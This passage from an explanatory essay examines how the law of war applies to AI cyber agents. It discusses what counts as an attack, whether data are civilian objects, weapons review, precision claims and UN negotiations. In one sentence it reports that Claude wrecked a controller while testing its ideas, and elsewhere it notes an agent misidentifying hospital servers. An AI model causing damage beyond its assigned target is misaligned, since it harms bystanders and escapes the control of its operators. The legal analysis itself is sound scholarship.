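The ICRC says that the people using an AI system must comply with the law, because the system cannot. If Norland's forces break the law, Norland is responsible as a state. But an honest mistake is not always a violation. A commander who took every feasible precaution and was misled by a false label on a server may have acted lawfully, even though a clinic lost its records.

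Convicting an individual is harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander who was merely careless about the agent's error rate may escape punishment even though Norland owes compensation. The agent's programmers are usually even further from the decision to attack. Several people may each have made a small mistake without intending to harm the clinic, which leaves a gap in accountability.

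Norland could not avoid responsibility by giving the agent to soldiers posing as independent hackers. The ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) says states remain responsible for people who act on their instructions or under their control. That control can be hard to prove, since attackers can hide or fake their identity.

The staff of an AI company that runs the agent for Norland are civilians, but the ICRC warns that they may lose their protection from attack if they take a direct part in the fighting. The company's data centre may also become a military objective.

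### Whether disabling a computer is an "attack"

Most of the rules in the table apply only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". States and scholars disagree about when an operation that breaks nothing physical counts as an attack. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), the law professor Rain Liivoja arranges the answers from narrow to broad. The table combines his categories with the national positions that Biggio and Kastelic collected. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 is an influential study of cyber law by an international group of experts.

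| What is enough to make an operation an attack | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Expected death, injury or physical damage | Israel, Denmark, Britain, Australia, Czechia; all the Tallinn experts accept at least this |
| Also a failure that requires new physical parts | Ukraine's defence ministry; most of the Tallinn experts |
| Also disabling a system without physical damage | The ICRC, France, Austria, Ireland, Japan, Colombia, Slovenia; a minority of the Tallinn experts |
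| Also corrupting or destroying certain data | Germany, Costa Rica, Pakistan |

The groups are approximate because many of the statements are vague. New Zealand, for example, counts loss of function as an attack if it is equivalent to the damage from a physical attack. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that had mentioned the meaning of "attack" in their positions, and classed six as restrictive and 12 as expansive. The other six took no clear side. The expansive view is more common among states that have taken a side, but most states have said nothing on the question.

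Israel defends the narrow view by pointing out that lawyers have always understood an attack to involve physical violence, and this view fits the wording of Article 49 better. The ICRC replies that the narrow view would let an army shut down a civilian bank or telephone network without considering proportionality. The ICRC's position fits the purpose of the rules better, and its argument seems the stronger one now that a shutdown can hurt civilians more than a broken window would.

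Even under the narrow view, an army must take constant care to spare civilians in all its operations, not only in attacks. It is less clear whether the army may aim an operation that is not an attack at a civilian target. Biggio and Kastelic first write that the principle of distinction applies to all military operations, but later write that it does not apply to those below the threshold for an attack.

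For Norland, the dispute matters only if the expected harm is mild. If the commander can foresee that patients will die, wiping the servers counts as an attack under every view in the table. If the hospitals can restore everything from backups within an hour, Norland may not have to weigh the disruption at all under the narrow view. Water suppliers and hospitals have special protection either way, so the dispute matters most for banks, schools and telephone companies. AI could make the disputed operations much more common.

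It can be hard to tell whether a cyber operation is legally an attack. In December 2023, a cyber operation against Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days and disrupted air-raid alerts. In the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026), Colonel Inna Zavorotko of Ukraine's defence ministry says this could plausibly be an attack under the ministry's standard. But that standard requires casualties, physical damage or the replacement of parts, and the effects she describes are outages and financial losses. Her conclusion would be easier to defend under the ICRC's broader definition.

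### Whether data count as objects

The Protocol protects "civilian objects", and its drafters in the 1970s were thinking of things people can see and touch. Only 11 states have addressed whether data qualify. Seven, including France, Germany and Austria, say yes, two are undecided, and Israel and Denmark say no. Israel and Denmark accept that deleting data can still be an attack if it will foreseeably harm people or physical things.

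The ICRC argues that a hospital or tax office should not lose protection by replacing its paper files with digital ones. This argument is persuasive because deleting a country's pension records could do more harm than burning down the office that holds them. Medical data already have some protection because the duty to respect medical services extends to their records.

Treating data as objects would also affect which targets an army may choose. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Biggio and Kastelic infer that an army might have to delete military data instead of destroying the building that holds them. Norland might then have to delete only the army's delivery schedule from a shared server and leave the hospitals' orders alone.

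### Whether a tool that chooses its own route can pass review

In an Article 36 review, a state assesses what a weapon will do in its normal or expected use. This is hard to assess for an AI agent because it may enter a different set of machines each time. In the ICRC's view, if users cannot understand and predict an autonomous weapon's effects, they do not control it, and it is indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC has called for a ban on such weapons. It has not called for an equivalent ban on autonomous cyber tools, but it wants states to review AI systems that enable cyber operations.

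Other lawyers think reviewers can deal with the problem case by case. Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland have proposed a nine-step review that starts by examining how the tool works, how far it can adapt and what safeguards it has. Under this approach, a tool might pass review for use against an isolated military network but fail for use on the open internet.

A tool is not unlawful merely because it chooses its own route to a target. A soldier sent to destroy a radar station also chooses a route, and the law mainly concerns what the soldier destroys. But an AI agent can do damage on the way, as Claude did when it wrecked a controller while testing its ideas. Reviewers would therefore have to test the whole operation, not just the final step.

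To be 95 percent confident that an agent chooses a wrong target in fewer than one run in 1,000, reviewers would need about 3,000 runs without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 percent). That result would apply only to networks like those tested. Small changes in instructions also greatly altered how Claude behaved in Anthropic's reruns. An army would have to repeat much of the work whenever it updated the model. A strict list of permitted targets, enforced by separate software that the agent cannot change, would be much easier to review than the agent's judgement.

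### The argument that AI makes attacks more precise

Norland's agent could also help the commander obey the law. Before damaging anything, it might spend a week mapping which organisations depend on each server. It might find that a separate program plans the army's fuel deliveries and that no hospital uses it. Norland could then disable that program and avoid the problem. Human analysts could do the same work, but they might take months and miss a connection in thousands of pages of technical records.

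Liivoja notes predictions that AI will make cyber operations more precise as well as more damaging. The ICRC accepts part of this argument, saying that AI tools may help armies estimate civilian casualties, choose less harmful weapons and recognise protected sites. It has also observed that many known cyberattacks hit only their intended targets.

Better mapping might prevent the kind of wider disruption caused by a cyberattack hours before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Hackers disabled modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which Ukraine's army used for communications. Nearly 9,000 customers of a French internet provider also lost service, and a German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. More than 20 governments publicly attributed the malware to Russia.

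Zavorotko, who works for one side in the war, calls this a clear case of an indiscriminate attack. It could also be read as an attack on a network the army used, in which case the question is whether the harm to everyone else was excessive. She also cites Ukrainian officials who said the attack had no tactical effect, but proportionality depends on the advantage the attackers expected, so the actual effect matters less. Still, anyone who had mapped the network would have known that it served civilians across Europe, though mapping would not have helped if the attackers already knew this and did not care.

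The ICRC's main reply comes from its chief legal officer, who points out that promoters of poison gas and blinding lasers also promised more humane warfare. The ICRC says it judges weapons by their actual effects, or by their foreseeable effects if they have not yet been used. By this test, a promise of precision counts for little until there is evidence that armies use the tool precisely. However, history only partly supports the ICRC's argument, because states banned gas and blinding lasers but kept guided bombs, which can hit a target with far less explosive than unguided ones.

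Precision can also encourage more attacks. If mapping reduced the civilian harm from each operation by 80 percent but made operations ten times as common, the total harm would double. A commander who trusts the map may also approve attacks near hospitals that would have seemed too risky without it.

Better tools should, however, make the law more demanding. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets, and AI may make feasible some checks that were impractical for human analysts. An army that uses an AI agent to break into a network would have trouble justifying not using one to find out who depends on that network.

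### What the law of war does not cover

The law of war applies only during an armed conflict and only to acts connected with it, so it does not cover the PaperCut break-ins or the AI tests that went wrong. National criminal law covers most such cases, but it is of little use against a hacker whose government refuses to extradite them.

A gang that robs a Sudland bank purely for money commits an ordinary crime, even in wartime. But the law of war applies to a civilian hacker who disables a clinic to help Norland. The ICRC quotes the International Criminal Court's prosecutors as saying that anyone can commit a war crime by cyber means, whether or not they act for a warring party.

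States that hack each other in peacetime must respect sovereignty, the ban on intervening in each other's affairs and the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* gives the example of an operation that opens a dam above a populated area, which would be a use of force just as a missile attack would. Most peacetime hacking does far less damage, and international law has no clear general ban on spying.

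In 2015, UN members also agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. Under two of them, states should not damage infrastructure that provides services to the public and should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws. At the time, the NSA was keeping the flaws behind EternalBlue secret from Microsoft. Because the norms are not binding, they gave Microsoft no legal right to a warning.

### Whether states are considering new limits

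In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together all states and the Red Cross movement, adopted a resolution on cyber operations in war, *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (2024). It reaffirms that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions protect civilians against cyber risks, and expresses concern that AI may increase the speed, scale and harm of malicious operations. The resolution is not a treaty. It calls for further study and does not settle what counts as an attack or whether data are objects.

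The UN has moved more slowly. At the July 2026 session recorded in *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (United Nations, 2026), Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, regretted that an earlier UN working group had left explicit language on the law of war out of its 2025 final report. Negotiators had also dropped a plan for a dedicated group on international law. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that some European states and the United States feared such a group would become a place to propose a binding treaty. They therefore helped to remove it, although they say the rules it would have discussed already apply.

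The Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026, may consider whether the law has gaps and whether states need new binding obligations. Russia wants binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAIIS. The European Union called existing law "fit for purpose" in July. The Pacific Islands Forum warned against moving too quickly to new obligations, because many states first need lawyers who can work with the existing rules. The ICRC asked states to consider extra limits on increasingly autonomous cyber tools. States have not agreed on any new limit.

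Agreement will be difficult because the UN Global Mechanism decides by consensus. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* notes that the old division over a treaty has carried over into the permanent body. AI cyber tools could also go unaddressed if two UN forums each leave the subject to the other. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) reports requests to avoid repeating other UN processes' work on AI, while Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, discuss a new UN forum on military AI. The Global Mechanism's thematic groups, one of which covers new technologies and critical infrastructure, are due to meet from 7 to 11 December.

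The digital emblem that the ICRC is developing is a smaller change with better prospects. It would mark the computers of protected medical services much as a red cross marks an ambulance, and an AI agent could check for it before acting. According to the Lieber Institute article, an attacker must be able to look for the emblem without revealing the search, and a hospital must be able to switch it off if it attracts attacks. A NATO-affiliated cyber centre tested one version in a 2025 exercise.

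States could adopt the emblem by amending a technical annex to Additional Protocol I, which is easier than negotiating a new treaty. The emblem would cover only medical services that may display the physical emblem, so many health databases and aid organisations would remain unmarked. In the Norland example, it might save the three hospital servers that the agent misidentified, if the hospitals had installed the emblem and Norland had told its agent to respect it.
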